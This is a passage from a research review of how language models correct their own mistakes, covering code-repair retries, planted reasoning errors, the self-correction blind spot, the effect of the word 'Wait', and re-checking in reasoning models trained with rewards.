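Programmers can run a program and see whether it works, so a model that writes code can get more reliable feedback than a user's opinion. Many coding tools return a failed program to the model with the test output and ask for a correction. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) compared this with simply asking for the program again.

Three Qwen2.5-Coder models each wrote programs for 378 small tasks. When a program failed, the model had up to eight more attempts under one of four conditions. It received only the original task, the failed program with a notice that it was wrong, the program with the test output, or the program and output with a request to diagnose the failure before rewriting. From Verma's pass rates, one can work out the share of initially failed tasks that each method solved:

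| | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task only | 42% | 45% | 38% |
| Failed program and notice | 28% | 28% | 32% |
| Failed program and test output | 28% | 34% | 35% |
| Test output and diagnosis | 28% | 36% | 41% |

Starting again worked best for the two smaller models. For the largest, it was statistically tied with diagnosis and used less than half as many tokens. The test output made no significant difference compared with the bare notice at any model size. Repair with test output raised the smallest model's total score by 12 points over no retry, but starting again raised it by 18.

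Verma attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an earlier answer, which Gu and colleagues also found when models revised mathematics solutions. Models that saw their failed program wrote one with almost identical text in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. Asking models to diagnose the failure weakened the effect. Adding solved programs from other tasks to the prompt did no measurable harm, so the longer prompt was probably not the cause. However, the scoring favoured variety, because a task counted as solved if any attempt passed.

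Anchoring was about as strong in the 7-billion-parameter model as in the smaller ones, but it did less damage. Verma attributes this to the better model having better first attempts to build on. Over six tests, including two with DeepSeek-Coder models, the quality of the first attempts closely predicted the loss from seeing the failed program (correlation 0.96).

Much of that correlation arises because weaker models fail more tasks and so have more to lose. As a share of failed tasks, the loss was 14% to 18% in the four tests with models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, 11% for DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion and 7% for Qwen with 7 billion. The smallest DeepSeek model got 20% of its first programs right and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen got 60%, yet both lost about 17% of their failed tasks. Size may therefore matter more than first-attempt quality, although six tests are too few to separate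 the two effects.

In *CodeChat-Eval*, Guo, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2026) also reported the repair rate, which is how often failing programs began to pass. Eight models wrote functions for 542 tasks and then received nine requests to change the style, structure or method without changing what the function did. Qwen 2.5 Coder with 14 billion parameters had the highest repair rate, at 12.6%. The smallest and largest models both had lower rates.

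This is weak evidence that medium-sized models correct themselves best, because the models did not see the test results and nobody asked them to fix anything. Guo and colleagues suggest that the repairs were a side effect of rewriting. The requests broke far more programs than they repaired, although larger models tended to lose a smaller share of their working programs. Over the session, the number of working programs fell by 67% to 69% for Llama with 8 billion parameters and by 50% to 56% for Llama with 70 billion. In the Qwen family, the 14-billion version lost a smaller share than the 32-billion one.

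### Models that test changes to themselves

A model may also have to produce its own test results. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), four Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters often ran out of tokens before finishing an answer. Their task was to reduce these failures by editing their own parameters (also called weights), without lowering accuracy.

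In each session, the model could write code to inspect and change its parameters, and could run itself up to 20 times. The software blocked ordinary training. To test an edit, the model ran its edited and unedited versions on the same practice problems with the same random seeds. It could then submit or withdraw the edit.

| | Tests run | What the model did | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
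| 2 billion | 0 | Made no edit; only 10% of its code runs worked | Unchanged |
| 4 billion | 17 | Kept adding harmful edits, then withdrew them all | Unchanged |
| 9 billion | 18 | Submitted a harmful edit | 47.5% → 0% |
| 27 billion, first session | 5 | Withdrew an edit that had failed | Unchanged |
| 27 billion, second session | 15 | Submitted an edit that its tests favoured | 57.2% → 58.3% |

The 4-billion-parameter model's tests showed that every edit broke it, but it kept adding edits until it had one run left. The 9-billion model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so it couldn't detect whether an edit made it fail problems it had previously solved. The 27-billion model first edited a late layer and dropped the edit when its accuracy fell. It then compared its internal states in finished and unfinished answers, moved to an earlier layer and submitted an edit that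 did better in all three of its tests.

The second session's shorter limit on answers left time for more tests. With the limit that all four sizes shared, the largest model improved nothing, though it identified its edit as a failure. In eight later sessions, the researchers' software checked each edit on reserved problems before the model submitted or withdrew it. The 27-billion-parameter model withdrew five times and submitted three edits, the best of which raised accuracy by 6.6 points.

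A second task allows a fairer comparison by size, because every model had the same limit. Fan and colleagues overwrote part of a copy of each model with noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero, and told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupted. The 27-billion-parameter model first guessed that the fault was in the first layers, but edits there did not help in its tests. It then searched the other layers and found a matrix containing a value 1,397 times the typical one. Limiting the extreme values raised the copy's accuracy on new problems to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The 4-billion and 9-billion models submitted edits that had scored zero in their own tests.

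Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but they analysed only one session per task at each smaller size, and another session might have gone better. The task also requires programming skill and knowledge of neural networks, and the smallest model failed before it had any feedback to use. The sessions with the 4-billion and 9-billion models are more informative because both models could run tests but did not use the results to guide their next edits.

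### What this implies about size

The storage argument implies that larger models should be more resistant to correction when they are wrong. Seo and colleagues found that larger models usually accepted true suggestions more readily and also rejected more false ones. This is only modest evidence against the argument, because the prompts contained no earlier answer for the models to defend.

The advantage of size is less clear when a model must work out the repair itself. In Lee's test, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had the same correction rate when they had room to reason. When given test output, Verma's models repaired 28%, 34% and 35% of their failed programs, from smallest to largest, but the largest model's failures were probably harder to repair. The weight-editing sessions suggest that size helps more when a model must also decide what to test and when to abandon an idea, but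 there were too few sessions to show how large the benefit is.

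## Mistakes planted in the model's reasoning

Correction rates are hard to compare across models because a larger model's remaining errors are usually harder to correct. Researchers can avoid this problem by putting an error in the first part of a solution and having the model continue from there. They know where the error is, and they can give the same one to every model.

If the software puts a flawed solution at the start of the model's answer, the model carries on as if it had written the flawed part itself. It may follow the error to a wrong answer or recover and reach the right one. The drawback of this method is that planted errors can be easier or harder to notice than the model's own.

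### Recovery during pre-training

In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Essential AI (2025) planted errors in the model's reasoning to find out when a model begins to correct mistakes. It tested 40 checkpoints of the open model OLMo 2, copies its developers saved at different points in pre-training. The checkpoints had 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters and no post-training. They answered questions from six datasets: two versions of GSM8K, two sets of puzzles about short Python programs, TriviaQA's factual questions, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

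For most of the datasets, a stronger model inserted small errors, such as a wrong sum or a faulty inference, into a correct chain of thought so that it led to a wrong answer. The checkpoint received the question, the flawed chain and the word "Wait," and continued the text. In a second version of the test, the checkpoint's own wrong answer served as the flawed chain.

Pairing 40 checkpoints with six datasets gives 240 combinations. In 231 of them, the checkpoint recovered from someone else's error at least once, and in 154 it recovered from its own error at least once. One recovery is a low threshold, since on one version of GSM8K a single success in 8,223 questions would have been enough. The paper also describes the second result as success in about 64.2% of "task attempts", but 64.2% is the share of combinations with at least one success.

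The trend with training compute is more informative than these counts. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of training compute averaged 0.76 over the six datasets when the errors came from other models, but 0.36 (ranging from 0.09 to 0.69) when they were the model's own. Checkpoints with more training wrote more often that their own answer contained a mistake (average correlation 0.72), but their accuracy in fixing it rose less consistently. The questions in the version with the model's own errors were also unusually hard, because Essential AI kept only those that every checkpoint of the same size had got wrong.

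Training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, so the correlation of 0.76 does not isolate the effect of model size. Essential AI also tested six Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones recovered from other models' errors more often.

### Does every right answer count as reflection?

Essential AI counts every right answer after a planted error as reflection. It calls the reflection explicit if the model writes that something is wrong, and implicit if it doesn't. But a model can also get the answer right without examining the flawed reasoning, by remembering the answer or solving the problem again from the question. Models with more training do both more often, so part of the upward trend in measured reflection may come from a general improvement in answering questions.

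This objection is strongest for TriviaQA, where right answers that mentioned no error became more common with training (correlation 0.62). On GSM8K, such answers showed no trend, while right answers that pointed out a mistake increased strongly (0.86). So at least in mathematics, most of the improvement came with explicit corrections.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often models simply pass over a planted error. They took problems that Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, had solved correctly, changed one step of its solution, deleted everything after that step and had the model finish. Another language model sorted the results:

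| | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without planted errors | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
| Ignored the error | 94.5% | 41.5% | 37.4% |
| Openly corrected it | 1.6% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| Followed it | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |

Gemma reflected on 96% of the GSM8K problems by Essential AI's rule, but it mentioned the error in fewer than 2%. It may have noticed other errors without mentioning them, since models can work things out within a forward pass. The boundary between ignoring and correcting an error is also uncertain. Two people who checked 500 of the results thought Gemma had ignored many of the errors it had supposedly corrected. On a random sample from BBH, they found it had followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the original labels.

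The difficulty of the problem mattered far more than the kind of error. When Jia and Mu altered a number, Gemma followed the error in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on the long arithmetic problems in BBH. They conclude that a model relies more on its written steps as a problem gets harder for it. This complicates comparisons between models of different sizes, because the same problem is easier for a larger model. The larger model may recover more often because it relies less on the flawed steps, even if it is no better at checking them.

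### Arithmetic slips and changed units

Model size helps much more with some planted changes than with others. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginnings of GSM8K solutions, both intact and with one of five kinds of change. They used 100 problems for each kind and divided each model's accuracy after the change by its accuracy with the intact beginning. The slope in the table is the increase in this ratio for every tenfold increase in parameters.

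| Change to the solution | Average loss of accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong calculation | 18.0 points | 0.194 |
| A result in different units | 8.6 points | 0.065 |
| Missing steps | 2.2 points | 0.031 |
| A false equation credited to the problem's author | 2.8 points | 0.026 |
| Irrelevant additions | 0.4 points | 0.006 |

In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives half of them away. The planted solution added 42 and 14 to make 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27. On a similar problem, Gemini 3 Flash called the planted number a typo and recalculated it. Among Mistral's models, the closest thing to a comparison within a family, planting a wrong calculation cut accuracy from 80% to 22% in the model with 3 billion parameters, from 98% to 69% in the one with 8 billion and from 97% to 89% in the one with 675 billion.

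The small slope for units is weaker evidence than it looks, because the unit changes were not mistakes. One solution gave a jogging time as 14,400 seconds instead of 240 minutes, the same length of time. Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that many questions didn't specify a unit, so a program that expected 240 could mark a reasonable answer wrong. The model sizes are also uncertain, because developers have not published five of the 13 and the researchers used guesses for those, including 2 trillion parameters for GPT-5.2.

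Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, also found an advantage for large models, but training explained a good deal of it. Seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model planted an error in them, and the first model continued. On GSM8K, the three models with fewer than 30 billion parameters lost 78 points on average. The three with 32 to 72 billion lost 45. (The paper's text gives 41.7, but the scores in its table average 45.)

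One of those three was QwQ, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, which lost only 29 points. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, which have more than twice as many parameters but no such training, each lost 53. DeepSeek-R1 lost almost no accuracy. However, QwQ's advantage depended on the style of the text it was continuing. After a planted error, it scored 66% when it continued its own opening but 24% when it continued another model's. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's training tied its habit of checking to its own way of writing.

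### Errors in the chains of reasoning models

Newer tests confirm that reasoning models usually recover from a single bad step. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took 600 math problems that nine open reasoning models had all solved. At five points in each chain of thought, they made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, inserting a false fact or replacing a step with text from Wikipedia. The model then continued the altered reasoning eight times, and they counted a problem as solved if most of the continuations were right.

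Most models solved nearly all the problems after every kind of change. Larger models generally did better, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. To see what caused the difference, von Recum and colleagues let one model finish a chain that another had begun. After a change, QwQ solved 97% of the problems when it took over from the smallest model, while the smallest model solved 67% when it took over from QwQ. Recovery therefore depended mainly on the model that finished the chain, and much less on the quality of the earlier steps.

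Reasoning models often responded to a change with a phrase such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right." Normally, about 15% of sentences in a chain expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after a change and returned to normal within about five sentences. When the researchers had another model paraphrase the chain so far, without changing its content, the share fell to about 8% and accuracy dropped. The paraphrase also made many chains much shorter, so the drop in accuracy may come from less reasoning as well as less doubt. Recovering from a wrong step made the chains of eight of the nine models 9% to 32% longer.

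Reasoning models are much worse at recovering when the planted text replaces the whole beginning of their thinking. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Sohee Yang, Sang-Woo Lee and colleagues (2025) planted chains of thought that contained no information about the question, answered a different question or reached a wrong answer. Most models could recognise a chain that answered an unrelated question as unhelpful when asked to judge it, and larger models did so more reliably. But they often continued with the unrelated question when the same chain was placed at the start of their own thinking.

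In three model families, larger models recovered less well than smaller ones from short irrelevant openings and were more likely to continue the thought they had been given. Similarly, in the experiment with flipped labels, larger models followed the prompt more closely when it contradicted what they had learned. The results of von Recum and colleagues are compatible with this, because most of their changes affected one step and left the model's own correct reasoning in place around it. The researchers also used only problems that every model could solve.

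### The same error in two places

A model that fails to recover may be unable to find the error, or it may be able to find it but not check for it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same error either at the beginning of the model's own answer or in the user's message. A model that corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own answer must have had the ability to correct it.

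Where a mistake appears can affect whether a model corrects it, even when the question is trivial. One model received the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" with the reply "The answer is 3." It stopped without correcting the reply when it was in the model's own turn, but explained that the answer is 2 when the reply was in the user's message.

Tsui used three sets of errors. The first contains 286 simple questions like this one. The second contains 1,313 GSM8K solutions in which GPT-4.1 planted a mistake, and the third contains 448 solutions to harder mathematics problems with real mistakes by a language model. The measure compares how often a model reaches the right answer in the two conditions:

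blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

On the GSM8K errors, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reached the right answer 1.9% of the time when the error was in its own turn and 65.2% when it was in the user's. Its blind spot is therefore

1 − 0.019 / 0.652 = 0.971

or about 97%. A model that did equally well in both conditions would have a blind spot of zero. Over the three sets and 14 open models without reasoning training, the average was 64.5%. Two commercial models had smaller but still substantial blind spots, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

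The test cannot separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of starting a new answer, a weakness that Tsui partly acknowledges. When the error is in the user's message, the model begins a new answer and can solve the problem from scratch without locating the mistake, but when the error is in its own turn, it has to interrupt a text already under way.

Llama 3.1 also did far worse in Tsui's experiment than in Jia and Mu's, where it followed only 12.4% of the errors planted in its GSM8K solutions. Jia and Mu tested only problems the model could solve, and some of the numbers they changed may not have affected the later steps. Tsui kept only GSM8K errors that led to a wrong answer. Recovery rates from different experiments are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

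### Does the blind spot shrink with size?

Larger models did not consistently have smaller blind spots. The results for the harder mathematics problems, in three families that came in several sizes, were:

| Model and parameters | Right, error in user's turn | Right, error in own turn | Blind spot | Right, own turn plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 18% | 2% | 89% | 19% |
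| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 36% | 25% | 32% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 58% | 14% | 76% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 61% | 15% | 75% | 44% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 71% | 25% | 64% | 70% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 75% | 8% | 89% | 53% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 79% | 35% | 56% | 71% |

In all three families, larger models did better when the error was in the user's turn, but not always when it was in their own. The blind spot was much smaller in the larger Llama, hardly differed between the two Qwen 2.5 models and was largest in the middle-sized Qwen3. The two Llama models are also different versions, so size may not fully explain the difference between them.

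Size made more difference to Qwen 2.5 on the GSM8K errors. With the error in its own turn, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 19% accuracy and the 72-billion one reached 58%. Qwen3 again showed no such trend, scoring 9%, 5% and 7% from smallest to largest. These results do not support the claim that larger models correct themselves less, though they do show that a model can get better at mathematics without getting better at correcting its own mistakes.

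### What the word "Wait" does

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. On the GSM8K errors, it raised the average accuracy of the 14 models from 18% to 80%, close to the 88% they reached when the error was in the user's turn. "But" and "However" raised it to about 60%. "Wait" contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to find most of these answers.

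Essential AI's experiments suggest how the word works. On GSM8K, the company compared "Wait," with no added text and with the sentence "Wait, I made a mistake". Let e be the share of answers in which a model openly points out an error after "Wait,". Accuracy then comes close to

e × (accuracy when told of a mistake) + (1 − e) × (accuracy with no added text)

where the last term counts only right answers that don't mention an error. Suppose a model points out an error in 40% of its answers, gets 60% right when told of a mistake and 10% right without any added text. The formula gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30, or 30%. "Wait" therefore seems to help by making the model more likely to look for a mistake. If it does look, it does about as well as if it had been told that there was one. Checkpoints with more training pointed out errors more often after the same word.

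"Wait" naturally comes before a correction, so a model that has just read the word tends to write one. This is pattern-matching in a sense, but it leads the model to recalculate. The model does not always recover fully. When Sohee Yang and colleagues added "But wait, let me think again" after a complete but wrong chain of reasoning, accuracy rose considerably but stayed well below what the models achieved from scratch.

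Adding the word after an ordinary mistake helps reasoning models only a little. When von Recum and colleagues tested this on logic problems, the share solved rose by at most about one percentage point after a wrong step or a false fact. The models already recovered from nearly all such errors without the word. When the inserted text was the opening of an unrelated chain of reasoning, adding the word raised the share solved by 7 to 21 points.

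Self-Correction Bench contains only wrong solutions, so it cannot be used to measure how often adding "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. The risk is real, because models often abandon right answers when users challenge them without giving a reason. It may be small for reasoning models, since accuracy hardly changed when von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after a correct step written by another model.

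### Too few corrections in the training examples

Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training. People who write sample answers usually submit a clean final version, so a model sees few answers that go wrong and then recover. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but" and "however" in eight collections of training examples. In five standard collections for models without reasoning training, the typical example contained none. In two collections of text by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Part of this gap comes from length, because reasoning models write far more per answer. The word "but" also doesn't always introduce a correction.

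A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Tsui trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 5,306 examples of text by reasoning models, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, yet the model's accuracy on the mathematical errors from GSM8K rose from 2% to 36% when the error was in its own turn.

The reduction of 76.0% somewhat overstates the improvement. The model became much better at correcting errors in its own turn, but its accuracy with the error in the user's turn fell from 65% to 56% on the same problems, which also makes the blind spot smaller. If that accuracy had stayed at 65%, the blind spot on these errors would have been 44% after training instead of 35%.

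DeepSeek's larger training runs allow a comparison between training and size. DeepSeek trained versions of both Llama models on about 600,000 solutions, many of which included corrections. On the GSM8K errors in the model's own turn, accuracy was:

| | Ordinary post-training | DeepSeek's training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 2% | 60% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 28% | 92% |

The training raised the small model's score by 58 points. Without it, the large model was only 26 points ahead of the small one. The large model was still well ahead after both received the training, so size and training both helped. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned through reward training to re-check its work.

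### Signs of an unused ability inside the model

If post-training only brings out an existing ability, traces of that ability should appear beforehand. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for them in Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, which had finished pre-training but had received no reasoning training. On 500 competition problems, it reconsidered its work in only 0.6% of its answers. The researchers then gave it the beginning of a reasoning chain written by a reasoning model of the same size, cut off just before that model wrote "wait". Qwen then reconsidered in 18.6% of cases, with no change to its parameters.

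These percentages count signs of reconsidering, such as the word "wait", rather than corrected mistakes. The borrowed text also came from points where a reasoning model had gone on to express doubt, so Qwen may have been continuing the style of that text. But Zhu and colleagues found that Qwen's internal states differed between places where it reconsidered and places where it did not. Strengthening the signal that corresponded to reconsidering improved accuracy on reasoning tests by up to 12%.

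Tsui ran a similar experiment on the blind spot, using the difference between the model's internal states when an error was in the user's turn and when it was in the model's own turn as a signal of where the error was. Shifting this signal towards the user's turn raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on the GSM8K errors from 2% to 26%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly changed the signal, so the word must activate correction in another way. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) offers a mathematical theory that instead explains the blind spot by how errors spread through the model's layers as it writes.

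### Mistakes that the models made themselves

The 64.5% blind spot was measured on errors that Tsui supplied. To test natural errors, Tsui took mistakes that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and presented them in the user's turn. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. With the planted GSM8K errors in the user's turn, Llama 3.1 had reached it in 65%.

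Tsui interprets the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models could have caught but didn't. Even that may be slightly too high, because some models will get a question right on a second attempt by luck, and Tsui didn't compare the results with a fresh attempt. The samples were also small, and the 4.3% is only about six of 138 mistakes.

Natural errors are harder to catch partly because they appear where the model has already failed, perhaps through one of the "deeper" errors that Li described, such as a misreading of the question, whereas a planted error can appear in a problem that the model finds easy. The problems were also difficult. Without the two sets of olympiad-level questions in one of the collections, the models caught 10.5% to 12.5% of their errors.

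A model that leaves a mistake uncorrected may lack the ability to correct it or may not be using the ability it has. Planted errors are good evidence of unused ability, since neither the word "Wait" nor 5,306 mostly non-mathematical examples could have taught a model the arithmetic it needed. More parameters aren't necessary to fix this kind of failure and don't reliably fix it. Because the rates on natural errors are low, it is unclear how many everyday failures are of this kind. If a model still can't solve a problem when the error is in someone else's text and it has room to start again, a reminder to check is unlikely to be enough. The model needs to get better at the problem itself, which is where the larger models in Tsui's table had the clearest advantage.

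## Re-checking inside the long answers of reasoning models

Reasoning models often question their own work without being told to. Their chains of thought often include phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and von Recum and colleagues found that these models usually recover from a single planted mistake. That finding does not establish how often a re-check changes the answer when no mistake has been planted.

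### How rewards for right answers produced long chains

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason without any sample solutions. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with no post-training, and gave it problems with checkable answers. It rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for using a fixed layout that separated the reasoning from the answer, regardless of how the model reasoned.

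R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each problem. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compared the reward r for each answer with the rewards for the whole group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The algorithm makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If answers with a re-check are right more often, the model learns to re-check, even though re-checking itself is not rewarded.

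Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the mathematics contest AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers became much longer. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, including "mistake", "check" and "however", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" hardly occurred at first but rose sharply after step 8,000. DeepSeek calls this an "aha moment", a phrase an intermediate version of the model used while solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation. The published excerpt ends before the answer, so it does not show whether going back helped.

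The word counts don't prove that re-checking became a larger part of the reasoning, because longer answers contain more words of every kind. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer at step 8,200, close to the point where "wait" became common. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that R1-Zero's right answers were about eight times as long as the base model's. Unless DeepSeek adjusted its counts for length, they could have risen without any increase in re-checks per line.

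### What the base models already did

Liu and colleagues also gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base and five other base models, and found that nearly all of them sometimes reflected. In one answer, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Essential AI had likewise found self-correction in OLMo 2 during pre-training. Liu and colleagues counted a problem as showing reflection if any of eight answers contained it, so reflection may have been rare. But reward training works on answers the model itself produces, so it can strengthen a rare habit more easily than create a new one.

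Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each problem on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once, and compared the answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of the problems, the answers with reflection were no more accurate. The re-checks may still have been useful, because a model may re-check mainly when its solution is already going wrong.

Some of the extra length may come from a flaw in GRPO, which divides each answer's advantage by the number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 is penalised by 0.00058 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but only 0.000058 if it has 10,000. Among wrong answers, training therefore favours long ones. When Liu and colleagues removed both this division and GRPO's division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer.

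In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced where the word "wait" comes from. They examined 18 cases of reward training on base models that almost never produced it. Median accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 42.9 points, but the word remained nearly absent in 17 cases. One 32-billion-parameter model produced "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens, yet improved from 10.8% to 91.4%, partly because the base model handled the prompt format poorly.

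Training text was a much more common source of the word. Thirteen of 14 models that had not used it before began using it after they trained on reasoning models' solutions. In OLMo 3, the word became common during mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training whose data included such solutions. Reward training then raised its frequency from about 5 to 13 per 1,000 tokens.

A model can also correct itself without using the word. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a replication of R1-Zero's training in which the model developed complex self-correction but never adopted the conversational tone. Kou and colleagues' counts are therefore evidence of where a way of writing came from, but only indirect evidence of where the ability to self-correct came from.

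Their second test says more about the ability. They gave OLMo 3, with 7 billion parameters, the beginning of a solution and recorded whether "wait" followed within two sentences:

| | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| After a planted wrong calculation | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| After correct steps only | 19.9% | 25.4% |

Kou and colleagues summarise such results with a measure from signal detection theory:

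d′ = z(share after an error) − z(share after correct steps)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. After reward training, d′ was 0.63 − (−0.66) = 1.29, up from 0.77. A model that wrote "wait" equally often with and without a mistake would score zero. Reward training made the word a better sign of a mistake without adding parameters, though the model also produced more false alarms.

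Model size had no such clear effect. Kou and colleagues ran the same test on two OLMo models that had learned from sample solutions before their reward training, this time also counting other words of doubt. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.02 and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.86. Each result comes from a single training run, and writing "wait" is only the first step in correcting an error.

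### Does a re-check change the answer?

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after a reasoning model has found an answer. They gave eight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, problems from five mathematics collections and collected 3,427 answers from each model.

Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, located the answers within each chain of thought. It read the problem and the numbered lines of the chain, then listed every line that gave a candidate answer or came within one trivial step of one. For instance, if a problem asks for the last three digits of N, a line stating that N = 123456 counts as giving the answer 456. The model did not judge whether the candidates were right. People checked 426 of the candidates and accepted about 94%.

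Kang and colleagues count everything after the first candidate as reflection. A program marked each candidate right or wrong, and the researchers compared it with the next one. In over 90% of cases, a right answer stayed right or a wrong answer stayed the same. In most models, fewer than 2% of re-checks turned a wrong answer into a right one. Re-checking took between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. (The averages in the paper's own table put the share of tokens at 15% to 41%.)

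The 90% figure is less bad than it sounds, because DeepSeek-R1's first answer was right 89% of the time, and even a perfect check would have confirmed it in those cases. The figure also includes simple repetition, because gpt-oss-120b had instructions to list an answer again whenever the reasoning model restated it.

It is more informative to compare the gain with the number of mistakes available to repair. From the published scores, one can work out the net share of wrong first answers that re-checking repaired, after subtracting the right ones it spoiled:

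| | DeepSeek-R1, first → final | Net repaired | Qwen3 8B, first → final | Net repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 85.8% → 86.2% | 3% | 67.9% → 70.8% | 9% |
| Olympiad problems | 78.4% → 82.6% | 19% | 72.7% → 80.3% | 28% |
| MATH-500 | 95.2% → 98.4% | 67% | 92.2% → 97.4% | 67% |

The 67% is probably too high. Only 5% to 8% of the first answers on MATH-500 were counted as wrong, and gpt-oss-120b made mistakes in about 6% of its listings, so some of those answers may have been misread. Still, re-checking appears to have corrected a fair share of the mistakes on easier problems and very few on the hardest.

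The net share showed no clear trend with model size. Averaged over all five collections, it was 14% for DeepSeek-R1, which has 685 billion parameters, 18% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, and 8% for another 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

Kang and colleagues also stopped Qwen3 at its first candidate answer. This saved 30% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, or about a quarter more wrong answers. The re-checks therefore improved accuracy somewhat, though a user who cares mainly about cost might accept the loss.

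### What models learn from solutions with re-checks

If re-checks rarely change an answer, it is odd that models improve when they train on solutions full of them. To find out why, Kang and colleagues took solutions that gave the correct answer more than six times and made six training sets by cutting them after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on each set. Every set had 28 million tokens, so the one with six candidates per solution covered half as many problems as the one with a single candidate.

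With solutions from Qwen3, the version with six candidates still gave better results, by 4.05 points on average. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and re-checks for 0.3. With solutions from DeepSeek-R1, better first answers accounted for 2.65 points and re-checks for 1.15, so the split depends on which model wrote the solutions. Kang and colleagues suggest that re-checks expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem, though they did not test this separately.

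Solutions that repeat a correct answer contain few corrections for a model to imitate. In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues varied the share of training solutions that corrected a wrong candidate answer, from none to all. Whatever the share, when the trained model gave a wrong candidate, its next one was right only 4% to 6% of the time.

Tsui, by contrast, found that training on about 5,300 examples of text by reasoning models made a model much better at correcting planted errors. The results are compatible, because Kang and colleagues' training sets all consisted of such text and differed only in how many successful corrections they contained.

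Reward training, like training on solutions, improved first answers much more than it increased the gain from re-checking. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it improved first answers by 7.7 points and added 0.1 points to the gain from re-checking. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

### Repairs on the way to the first answer

All these results depend on Kang and colleagues' definition of reflection, which covers only what a model writes after its first answer to the problem. Suppose that early in a ten-step solution a model writes 17 × 6 = 112, corrects this to 102 and works through the remaining steps to the right answer. By their definition, the model got the problem right on the first try and did not reflect, even though it found and corrected a mistake.

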